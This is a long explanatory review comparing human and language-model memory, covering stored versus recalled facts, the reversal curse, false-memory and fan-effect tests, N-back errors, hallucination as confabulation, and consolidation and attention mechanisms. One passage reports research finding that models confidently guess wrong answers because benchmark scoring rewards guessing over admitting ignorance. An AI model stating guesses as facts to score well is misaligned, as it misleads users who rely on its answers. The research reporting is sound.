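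Researchers usually can't keep real facts out of a model's training. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, chosen to be hard to guess. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the article's text leading up to it. For this test they turned off "thinking", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, so the models had less chance to infer the fact.

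By this standard, the best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. But when they answered without thinking and didn't have the article's text as a cue, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions about the fact.

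The gap between storing and recalling facts was larger for obscure ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

Among facts that models optimized for thinking had failed to recall directly, thinking let them get 40–65% of those they had stored right, but no more than 20% of those they hadn't. If thinking mainly helped models make inferences, it should have helped more with facts they hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues compare this to a person retrieving a name on the tip of their tongue by thinking about related things, though they don't claim that the processes are the same.

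### The reversal curse

Two of the four questions about each fact reversed the order in which the article gave it. For example, if an article said that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reversed question would be which band played its first gig there. Language models used to be strikingly bad at such questions.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given a description worded as in training, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description 0.1% of the time. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people, naming a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but naming the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

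The reversal curse occurs because training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, doesn't directly train the model to predict A after B. More data doesn't fully solve the problem, because most facts appear so rarely on the web that many never appear in the other order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got much better results by also training models on text with its word order reversed, keeping units such as names intact.

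Another remedy is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train a model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that a model trained this way correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities, while a model given standard training scored near zero. If training never hid the name that answered the reversed question, the score fell to zero. The model's internal activity suggested that it had stored the reversed fact as a second entry, rather than learning one fact usable in both directions.

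For well-documented facts, the reversal curse is now fairly mild. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and thinking cut the difference from 9 points to 2. This is compatible with the near-zero scores in controlled tests, because those tests make sure the model has seen each fact in only one order, whereas facts on Wikipedia also appear elsewhere, often in the other order.

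Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. They conclude that the models know the connection in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But if "Oasis" is on the list, a model can start from Oasis and get to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. Models can also fail reversed questions even with a list, as the fine-tuned Gemini model did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, where it almost never picked the right name from four.

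### Reciting backward

Berglund and colleagues assume that people can reverse a fact. For example, someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer "Who was the first woman in space?" They didn't test people, but the assumption seems safe for simple facts like this.

People find it much harder to recall a memorized text backward than forward. Most adults can say at once which letter follows Q, but many have to recite from a little earlier in the alphabet to find the letter before it. GPT-4 had a similar difficulty in a small test of 20 poems reported in *Anchor function* (2024), giving the next line correctly 95% of the time and the previous line 5% of the time. Reciting forward can help the model too. In *RECALL* (2025), GPT-4 could find the line before a given line of the US national anthem when prompted to write out the surrounding lines first.

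People, though, only partly favor recalling things in forward order. When they recall a list in any order they like, remembering one item tends to bring back its neighbors. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the usual finding that this helps both the next item and the previous one, but the next one more. In the controlled tests of the reversal curse, GPT-3 showed no detectable benefit in the backward direction, giving the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Lists and facts are different material, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a person who learns two things together usually forms some link in both directions, while a model trained only to predict the next token may form a link in just one.

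## Do language models make the memory errors that people make?

Psychologists have tests that make people misremember in predictable ways, and researchers have given many of these tests to language models. If a model fails where people fail and gives the same kinds of wrong answers, that is some evidence that its memory resembles human memory. But most of these experiments leave the studied material in the model's input, so they measure memory in the context. Fewer look for human-like errors in memory stored in the weights.

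### False memory for words

In the best-known test, called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott test, an experimenter reads out a list of related words, such as "bed", "tired", "dream", "blanket", "doze", "snore", "nap" and "yawn". When people then write down the words they heard, many include "sleep", the lure, which is not on the list. James Deese published the first version in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995).

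In Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, 30 students heard 16 lists and tried to recall half of them. They wrote down the lure 55% of the time, slightly more often than words from the middle of the list. On a later recognition test, they accepted 72% of the lures from lists they had only heard and 81% from lists they had also tried to recall. For the recalled lists, they usually said they remembered hearing the lure rather than just finding it familiar. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found that the rate of false memories varied widely from list to list.

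One explanation is that hearing "bed" and "dream" brings "sleep" to mind, and people later mistake the thought for a word they heard (a failure of source monitoring). Another, from fuzzy-trace theory, is that they remember the gist of the list and "sleep" fits it. Roediger and colleagues later found that warning people about the effect reduced the error if the warning came before they heard the lists, but not if it came just before the test. So at least part of the error seems to arise while people are listening.

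Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a study list of 120 words, made up of eight themed lists, and then asked it about words one at a time. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight models a similar test, using 12 lists and 30 versions of the prompt. The table shows how often the models and Roediger and McDermott's students said that a word had been on a list. The students' figures are for lists they had heard but not tried to recall.

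| | Lures | Unrelated new words | Studied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 11% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

Cao and colleagues consider GPT-4.1's result highly consistent with the human effect. Like people, the model accepted lures more often than unrelated words, but the gap was 6 points, compared with 61 for people. With so few themed lists, a single word could account for a gap that small. Two smaller models they tested, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, accepted no lures.

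More importantly, people accept lures about as often as words they really heard, and no model came close to doing so. De Langis and colleagues found that the larger models they tested rejected nearly every lure, and concluded that such models aren't susceptible to this kind of false memory. Qwen2 7B accepted unrelated words as often as lures, so its errors came from being bad at the test rather than from false memory.

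Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, found a high rate of false memory in embeddings rather than in a language model's answers. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Many search systems store documents this way and retrieve the ones whose embeddings are closest to the query's. "Sleep" is close to "bed", "doze" and the other studied words, so a program that accepts any word close enough to them will tend to accept "sleep" too. With one embedding model, the program accepted 58.3% of the lures at a setting that rejected every unrelated word.

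A proof in the same study shows why a stricter setting can't fully solve the problem. Suppose the program scores a word by a weighted sum of its numbers, and the lure's numbers are an average of the studied words' numbers. The lure's score is then the average of their scores. If three studied words score 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90, the lure scores 0.88, and any cutoff high enough to reject it also rejects at least one studied word. Real lures are only roughly averages, so some can still fall below the cutoff.

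When Barman and colleagues put the same lists in a prompt and questioned the language model Qwen2.5 7B about them, it rejected every lure. They point out that the model can check the actual words, which are still in its input.

*The Geometry of Forgetting*, an earlier paper by the same group (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), presents the 58.3% as a close match to a human rate of about 55%, but the two figures come from different kinds of test. The 55% is how often Roediger and McDermott's students wrote down a lure without prompting, whereas the program was given words to accept or reject. On that kind of test, the students accepted 72% to 81% of lures. A second embedding model accepted only 20.8%, so the near match looks like a coincidence. All five researchers list the company Sentra as an affiliation and declare financial interests in another, Dynamis Labs, so they may have a commercial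 stake in their conclusion that AI memory needs new designs.

The errors in embedding search can reasonably be called human-like, at least in kind. The term doesn't fit a language model that has the list in its context. The model rejects "sleep", but so would a person who could reread the list. A fairer test would train a model on the lists and then ask about them without showing them. Orhan's recognition test came close to this, and the models' accuracy after a single exposure doesn't look human-like either.

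### Facts that share a person or a place

Models make one of the standard human errors when facts in their context overlap. In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson had people learn sentences that placed people in locations, such as a hippie in a park. People took longer to judge whether they had studied a sentence when its person or place appeared in more of the sentences they had learned. Psychologists call this the fan effect, because several facts fan out from one item.

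Cao and colleagues measured errors rather than response time, which doesn't mean the same thing for a model as for a person. They gave GPT-4.1 facts about invented objects and locations, with each item appearing in 1 to 20 facts. They then asked about the studied pairs and about false pairs made by recombining them. For example, if the facts put the doctor in the park and the lawyer in the church, a false pair would put the doctor in the church.

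As the number of facts per item rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4.1 went from accepting 16.9% of the false pairs to accepting 52.5%, while its recognition of real pairs stayed high, at 97.0% with 1 fact and 98.8% with 20. In a 1983 experiment by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross, people's false alarms likewise rose from 9% to 22% as the number of facts went from one to four, with no consistent drop in how many real facts they recognized. In a 1977 experiment, however, people also began to miss real pairs.

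In Anderson's own theory, each extra fact weakens the link to all the others, so studied pairs should become harder to recognize. GPT-4.1's results better fit a rival theory, in which a pair seems familiar if its parts are familiar, whether or not they were studied together.

The figure for 20 facts per item should be treated with caution. Cao and colleagues describe using 20 objects and 20 locations at each level, which allows only 400 pairs. The model studied all 400 at the highest level, so any false pairs at that level must have included items from other levels. The length of the test also affected the results. Each run had 1,960 questions in one growing input, and false alarms rose from 12.7% near the beginning to 64.9% near the end.

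General knowledge learned in training can also affect a model's memory for a list in its context. In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave six models a list of birds and asked whether a particular bird was on it. When the bird was missing, two of the models were less sure that it was missing if it was a typical bird, such as a robin, than if it was an unusual one. Roberts and colleagues compare this to searching a deck of cards, where a person might worry about having overlooked a common card but would expect to notice an odd one. The other four models showed no significant effect, and no model showed it for birds that were on the list.

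### Order, position and digits

People who recall a list in any order remember the first and last items best. Cao and colleagues looked for this serial position effect in GPT-4.1 with 12-word lists and found none, but the model recognized every word, so no difference between positions could appear. Their test also measured recognition, where people's serial position curve is usually flatter than in recall.

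With much longer inputs, several studies have found that models use information in the middle less than information at either end. People show a similar pattern when they recall a list, but theirs can change in ways that there is no obvious reason to expect in a model. For instance, if people count aloud for half a minute before recalling the list, they lose their advantage for the last few words. In Cao and colleagues' false-memory test, GPT-4.1 recognized every studied word even after a set of arithmetic problems, because the list was still in its input.

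The most human-like error that models make when recalling from their context is another kind of position error. In the N-back task, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of places earlier. Suppose the letters are R, T, K, R and the task is to look two places back. The last R should be compared with T, so the answer is no, but the R three places back is a lure that tempts people to say yes. People make most of their false alarms on lures like this.

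*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on the task. When the models had to look two places back, the median model wrongly accepted 79% of the lures that were one place off, compared with 4% of other letters that didn't match. The models usually had the information needed to avoid this error. A simple program that read a model's internal activity could tell real matches from lures almost perfectly, even in most of the cases where the model answered wrongly. When Gong blurred the identity of the competing letters inside the models, the models did better in 42 of 43 comparisons. The results fit theories that attribute the limits of human working memory to interference.

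That is better evidence of a resemblance than the word lists provide, because it concerns the kind of error and part of its cause. But it may not apply to stronger models. The largest of the 15 has 14 billion parameters, and all of them had to answer immediately. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored almost perfectly on all ten tasks, which included N-back, repeating digits, retelling a story and finding a route on a memorized map.

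Wang and colleagues wanted models that could stand in for human students, so they tried to make the models forget. Telling a model to imitate a person in a psychology experiment usually had little effect, and it changed nothing in the digit task, where every model far outdid the average person. Reminding models that human memory is limited made some of them fail, but in unusual ways. They typically repeated the whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Their wrong answers had the right number of digits 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

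People also tend to lose several digits in a row. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71% of the time for people and 56% of the time for these models. When the models had to work from four short notes instead, the figure was 94%, because they often left off the end of the string. A model can therefore match a human score while making errors that are clearly unlike a person's.

Repeating a list of digits is harder in reverse order for both people and language models. De Langis and colleagues cite typical human spans of seven digits forward and five backward. The models they tested could repeat more than 50 digits forward, but most managed only 11 to 20 backward, a much steeper drop.

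Tests of a model's memory for its context can also mislead about the memory in its weights. When Cao and colleagues replaced the people and locations in their facts with nonsense strings, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 96.8%. People usually remember real words better than nonsense. Orhan's models, which had to store the material in their weights, also did far worse with random words than with sentences. In this respect, memory in the weights is more like human memory than memory in the context is.

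### Similar facts in the weights

People forget more when they learn something similar afterward. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a test of whether models do too. Researchers fine-tuned a model on invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names.

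After the model was fine-tuned on a million new facts with realistic names, its accuracy on facts left out of the fine-tuning fell by 39 percentage points. When the new facts used random codes instead of names, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, however many facts the researchers added. If the model had run out of capacity, the codes should have done about as much damage as the names. Instead, the harm depended on how much the new items resembled the old ones, which looks like what psychologists call interference.

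Barman and colleagues report a similar pattern for facts that Qwen2.5 7B learned in its original training. It answered every question correctly when there were few similar texts on Wikipedia, but only 11.3% when there were more than a thousand. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not experimentally vary the number of similar facts, so the groups could differ in other ways, such as how well known their subjects were. A perfect score would also be surprising for a small model on such questions, so that group may have contained only a few easy ones.

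Models also make errors because they lack room to store every fact. A fact with *K* equally likely answers takes log₂ *K* bits to store, or 3 bits if there are eight answers. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) shows that a model with fewer than log₂ *K* bits per fact for a set of unrelated facts must get some of them wrong, including facts that were in its training data. The proof assumes that the facts have no pattern. If there is a pattern, the model can save space by learning it, but may then get the exceptions wrong.

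An overloaded model's errors follow a pattern. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports on small models with too little capacity for the facts they had to learn. In 78% to 84% of their errors, the model had found the right subject but mixed up different facts about it. This is like being asked for a person's birthplace and leaning toward the city where that person works. The correct answer typically still ranked about third among 4,096 possible answers.

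This is one of the closest parallels in the weights to human error. People, too, often remember the parts of something correctly but put them together wrongly, as when one of Bartlett's readers attributed a remark about arrows to the wrong man. But these were tiny models trained on artificial facts. For the largest models, lack of storage capacity is probably a minor cause of error on facts like those Calderon and colleagues tested. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were on facts it had stored but failed to recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model hadn't stored fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of errors.

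### Retelling a story

Bartlett also passed stories along chains of readers, and researchers have repeated the exercise with models. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had ChatGPT summarize a story, then summarize its own summary, and so on. They used material from five earlier experiments with people. Like the participants in those experiments, ChatGPT was more likely to keep details that were negative, social or threatening, that fitted gender stereotypes, or that broke the ordinary rules of biology.

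*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) followed longer chains and found that texts that began quite differently could become more alike in tone and other properties. The drift was stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom. It resembles the way Bartlett's readers made a strange story more like the ones they knew.

Bartlett's readers had to put the story away before retelling it, whereas a model has the story in its input the whole time. Most models could copy it without a mistake if instructed to, so the changes they make when retelling it aren't evidence of forgetting. The changes show what a model tends to write when it has a choice, and that tendency comes from its weights and works somewhat like a schema.

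To run a chain through the weights, one would train a model on a text, train the next model on the first one's output, and so on. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) did this with a small model and Wikipedia articles in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The rarer kinds of content disappeared first, much as unfamiliar details did in Bartlett's chains. But after nine rounds, a prompt about medieval church building led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors, whereas people at the end of a long chain produce a simpler, more conventional story that makes sense to them. The comparison is loose because the models were trained to imitate a large collection of articles, not to retell a single one.

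### Is hallucination confabulation?

When a language model fluently states something false, most people call it a hallucination. The word is an odd choice, because a hallucination is a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody has spoken. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", which neurologists use for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give without meaning to deceive. For example, a patient who has spent a week in the hospital may say they were on a business trip yesterday and describe it in detail.

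Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that healthy people confabulate all the time and that language models do much the same. In lectures he has used the example of John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, who in 1973 described dozens of White House conversations to the Senate committee investigating Watergate. Dean gave so much detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. It then emerged that Nixon had recorded the conversations.

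In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's Watergate testimony with transcripts of the recorded conversations. Dean got almost every detail of a September 1972 meeting wrong. For instance, Nixon hadn't asked him to sit down or made the opening remarks Dean remembered. But Dean was right about the most important point, that Nixon knew about the cover-up and approved of it. Neisser concluded that Dean had combined many conversations into a few memorable scenes and exaggerated his own role in them.

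Hinton concludes that neither people nor neural networks keep stored copies of events. In his view, both use connections that experience has changed to produce something plausible, which may be right or wrong. This is largely correct about how language models write, since they use the same procedure whether they quote or invent. It also fits the models that attached the wrong fact to the right subject.

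But many hallucinations don't resemble Dean's errors. Dean had been present for the conversations he misremembered, and he got the gist right. In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Those decisions never existed, so ChatGPT could not have been misremembering them, and there was no gist to get right. Hallucinations like these are more like the hospital patient's business trip, though even such patients often build their stories from pieces of real memories.

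*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) objects to both "hallucination" and "confabulation". It argues that "confabulation" wrongly suggests that a model normally reports what it remembers and only sometimes fills a gap with something false, when it is always producing likely text. This objection is only partly convincing, because on a reconstructive account people also produce true and false memories by the same process. Another difficulty with the term is that confabulation means being unaware of the error, and whether a model has any usable sign that it is wrong is a separate question.

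Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on a comparison with human memory. The first part concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This reasoning relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next item will be new, and on the fact that a model can only guess at a birthday it hasn't seen.

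The second part explains why later training doesn't stop the guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Developers train and choose models to do well on such tests. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, published results with the paper that show the effect. On a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, was right 22% of the time but wrong only 26% of the time, because it declined to answer the rest.

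The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence level *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know.

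People respond to incentives too. Gauld and Stephenson found few errors when they told participants to write down only what they were sure of, though they tested participants immediately. But the students who accepted "sleep" mostly weren't guessing, because they reported remembering the word. The incentive to guess explains why a model answers when it could decline, but not which wrong answer it gives or why GPT-5.2 fails to recall facts it has stored. Interference between similar facts may explain some of those errors.

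Repeating a question can help distinguish guesses from distorted memories. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, which looks like guessing. Bartlett's readers, by contrast, tended to keep their mistakes from one retelling to the next. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may have stored something false or confused two facts, although it could also just be repeating the same guess.

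In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" to mean wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. DeepSeek-V3 confabulated a birthday by this definition, but a stable false memory like one of Dean's wouldn't count as confabulation.

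## Are the mechanisms of recall alike?

Hinton argues that people and neural networks both rebuild the past instead of storing copies of it. This is a claim about mechanism, and errors like John Dean's can't settle it because quite different mechanisms can produce similar errors. A better test is to compare how neuroscientists think people recall things with what researchers have found inside language models.

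### Fast and slow learning in the brain

According to the leading account, the brain learns from an event twice, first quickly and then slowly. The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobes, records the event after a single exposure. It probably stores an index to patterns of activity across the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, rather than the whole scene. When a cue reactivates part of a pattern, the index brings back the rest. *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (2026) summarizes this idea, called hippocampal indexing theory.

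Later, during rest, the hippocampus replays its stored patterns, and each replay slightly changes the connections in the neocortex. Over many replays, the neocortex learns what different events have in common. Eventually it can produce the gist of an old event with little or no help from the hippocampus. Psychologists call this consolidation. Learning slowly helps because a network that changed a lot after every event would overwrite what it had learned from earlier ones.

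Much of the evidence comes from brain damage. People with a damaged hippocampus can lose recent memories but keep old ones, which would make sense if the old ones had come to depend on the neocortex. But the memories they keep are often more like knowledge of facts than like reliving an event. A rival account, multiple trace theory, therefore holds that vivid, detailed recollection always needs the hippocampus, however old the memory is. If so, even very old memories don't end up in a single network that resembles a language model's weights.

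### Recall as the work of a generative network

Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, simulated this account with two neural networks. The first, a Hopfield network, represented the hippocampus. It stores a pattern after one exposure and returns the whole pattern when given part of it. Spens and Burgess stored 10,000 simple images of colored shapes in this network. When given random noise, it settles on one of its stored images, and they used these outputs as replays to train the second network, which represented the neocortex. The second network compresses each image into 20 numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Twenty numbers are too few to record every pixel, so the network has to learn what such images usually look like.

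In a fuller version, the hippocampus stores only general concepts and whatever the second network predicted badly. Someone who meets a strange animal in a forest would store "forest" as a concept and the animal in detail.

The simulation reproduced several human distortions. Handwritten digits looked more typical when recalled. Scenes shown from unusually close or far away shifted toward a normal distance, as people's memories of photographs often do. A blurred shape was recalled as more like a cube when stored with the concept "cube" and more like a sphere when stored with "sphere". In the word-list test for false memory, the simulation often recalled the lures, and more often with longer lists.

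Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, extended the idea to stories, with the language model Mistral 7B as the neocortex. They used 500 short stories about everyday events, and the full procedure has four steps:

1. A small network condenses a story into a list of numbers that represents its gist. This takes up only one token's worth of space in Mistral's input.
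2. Mistral scores each phrase of the story by how surprising it is given the gist, and the artificial hippocampus stores the most surprising phrases along with the gist.
3. To recall the story, Mistral receives its first line, the gist and the stored phrases, and writes the story out.
4. To consolidate the story, the researchers train Mistral on what it wrote, not on the original.

In one story, Jane oversleeps on the first day of a new job and arrives an hour late. When Mistral recalled the story from its gist, it added that Jane got lost looking for the office. Before consolidation, Mistral incorrectly answered that traffic had made her late, and afterward it correctly answered that she overslept. After the researchers trained it on other stories, it added that Jane was saving up to buy a house. The researchers left the surprising phrases out of these tests, which probably made the distortions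 larger.

They also trained five copies of Mistral on Wikipedia articles, each copy on a different subject, and then on "The War of the Ghosts", the story Bartlett used. In the retellings, the copy trained on sport had the men play football, and the copy trained on health had a doctor bandage the wounded man. There were more of these intrusions when Mistral chose less probable tokens more often, but the story was distorted even when it always chose the most probable token. In another test, Mistral tended to continue everyday stories that stopped too early and trim those that ran past their natural ending. People make the same changes when they remember videos.

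These errors are among the most Bartlett-like that anyone has produced from a model's weights, since Mistral retold the story without the text in its prompt. They also help explain why models can copy so exactly in other conditions. In the full simulation, Mistral learns from its own imperfect retelling, so Spens and Burgess call consolidation an "approximation of an approximation". In ordinary training, a language model learns from the original words, so with enough copies the same kind of network can end up reciting the text.

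### Combining a trace with an expectation

A simple formula shows how one process can produce both accurate and invented memories. Xu, Hemmer and Zhang (2024), in *Towards a Generalized Bayesian Model of Reconstructive Memory*, describe a standard theory in which people remember a quantity by averaging a noisy memory trace with what they expect from experience:

estimate = *w* × expected value + (1 − *w*) × trace

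*w* = (trace spread)² / [(trace spread)² + (expected spread)²]

Suppose you are trying to remember someone's height. You expect people in that group to be about 170 cm tall, with a standard deviation of 10, and you remember this person as about 190 cm. If your memory is fairly precise, with a standard deviation of 5, then *w*, the weight on the group average, is 25/125, or 0.2, and your estimate is 186. If your memory is vague, with a standard deviation of 20, then *w* is 400/500, or 0.8, and your estimate is 174, much closer to the group average. The same formula gives both estimates, and under the theory's assumptions no other estimate has a smaller average squared error.

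This formula also predicts that expectations will pull the most unusual items furthest toward the average. With a trace spread of 5, it would lower a remembered height of 190 cm by 4 cm and one of 230 cm by 12 cm. In experiments, however, the pull levels off or shrinks for very unusual items. Xu and colleagues can explain this by assuming that people also judge whether an item belongs to the category. If it probably doesn't, the category's average has little influence.

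The same reasoning applies to words, which can't be averaged but can be assigned probabilities. Suppose general knowledge makes "boats" four times as likely as "canoes" in a sentence about a river. If a weak memory trace favors "canoes" by two to one, "boats" is still the better guess, with a probability of 67%. If a strong trace favors "canoes" by a hundred to one, "canoes" is the better guess, at 96%.

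A language model's next-token probabilities can be sharply peaked or fairly flat, much as human memory traces can be strong or weak. A firmly memorized passage produces a sharp peak at the author's word, while a weakly learned one spreads the probability over several plausible words.

The parallel is imperfect because training merges the trace and the expectation into the same weights, so a model doesn't store them separately and combine them at recall. Morris and colleagues measure memorization by subtracting what a reference model could have predicted, which separates the two only in the analysis. A sharp peak in a model's next-word probabilities doesn't prove memory for a particular text either, since "time" is highly probable after "once upon a" simply because the phrase is common.

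Experiments inside models suggest that exact recall involves some filling in. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* trained pairs of Pythia models on nearly identical data, inserting extra passages for only one model in each pair. The other model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorized passages without having seen them. Disrupting the internal activity that came from a passage's opening changed some of the later tokens but left others intact, such as a closing parenthesis that depended on an earlier opening one. The researchers suggest that the model memorizes some of the tokens and fills in the rest by ordinary prediction, much as people seem to recall half-remembered songs.

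*Reason to Rote* (2025) offers similar evidence. In models that had memorized wrong answers, the parts of the network involved in memorization included those used for general problem solving.

Reciting memorized text relies on somewhat different parts of a model than other tasks do. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split the weights of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model into components and ranked them by how much the model's predictions across ordinary text depended on them. Recitation relied more on the low-ranked components, and removing those suppressed it. Removing them also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, so they aren't a separate store of quotations. The model could still reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text.

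### Finding a memory by its content

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have a retrieval mechanism that resembles some theories of human memory. It is called attention. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, explain it with the index of a book. An entry in the index helps a reader find a page but doesn't contain what the page says. In a transformer, each token in the input likewise gets a key, which is used to find it, and a value, which is the information it supplies. The position the model is working on gets a query. The model compares the query with every key and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best:

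output = α₁**v**₁ + α₂**v**₂ + …

Each token's weight α depends on how well its key matches the query. If the only tokens are "guitar", which scores 3, and "bike", which scores 1, "guitar" gets e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88% of the weight, and "bike" gets 12%. This retrieval doesn't require the position of "guitar" in the text.

Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain also separates keys from values, storing keys in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and values in the neocortex. In their view, people forget mostly because they can't find a memory, not because it is gone. That fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that the best models fail to recall many facts they have stored. However, those facts were in the models' weights, whereas attention searches a model's context.

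Gershman and colleagues also cite a proof that the output of a simple kind of layer, trained in the usual way, can be rewritten as a key-value memory containing every training input. The proof doesn't close this gap, because nobody can recover all the inputs from a layer of fixed size once it has learned from more text than it can hold. Similarly, a running total depends on every number added to it, but nobody can work out the separate numbers from the total.

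Direct evidence that attention resembles human recall is limited. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* reports that some attention heads, the units that carry out these searches, behave like a well-known mathematical theory of how people recall lists. This comparison is with a theory rather than with brain recordings. Raccah and colleagues tested whether GPT-2's attention weights could predict which words of a story people remembered. They found no relationship in most of the layers they tested and a very weak one in another.

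### What language models lack

The largest difference is that a model's weights include no separate, fast store for single events. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization*, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce only about 12 tokens of a passage it had seen once, even though the batch containing the passage was much smaller than those in Pythia's normal training. A model's context can hold a single event exactly, but only while the text stays there. To build a whole memory system, Spens and Burgess had to add an artificial hippocampus to Mistral. An assistant that looks things up in stored documents has a similar arrangement, but its weights usually aren't trained on what it finds.

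People's memories can also change when they recall them, whereas a model's weights stay the same however often it recites a passage. The words it has just written can affect what it writes next, but only while they remain in its context. The weights change only if someone trains the model again, as Spens and Burgess did with Mistral's own retellings.

Forgetting in a model likewise comes only from further training, not from the passage of time. In the 2026 simulation, forgetting was faster than Spens and Burgess would expect in people. They suggest that the brain, unlike language models, has ways of protecting old memories, possibly including replay within the neocortex.

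Finally, people remember experiences, whereas a text model learns only from text. Spens and Burgess give the example of a day at the beach, which a person might store as the concepts "beach" and "sea" together with an unfamiliar song or the look of one sandcastle. This difference matters less for memory of a text, since Bartlett's readers also had only words on a page, though they could fill gaps with what they knew of real rivers and boats.

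### Do human-like effects come from the text?

If the mechanisms are so different, something else must explain why models sometimes show human memory effects. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, argues that models learn these effects from human writing. People organize their writing in ways that suit human memory, and a model trained on enough of it picks up the pattern.

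Janik gave GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by other text. He then checked whether "guitar" was the most probable noun after "Paul has a". GPT-J did best with facts near the beginning and end of a list, as people do. It also did better when a fact came with extra detail, such as Paul playing the guitar in a garage band. New facts about the same people hurt recall much more than meaningless filler ("Humpty Dumpty", over and over). Repeating the list helped more when the repetition came after a gap. These findings concern memory for text in the context, which Janik distinguishes from memorization of training passages.

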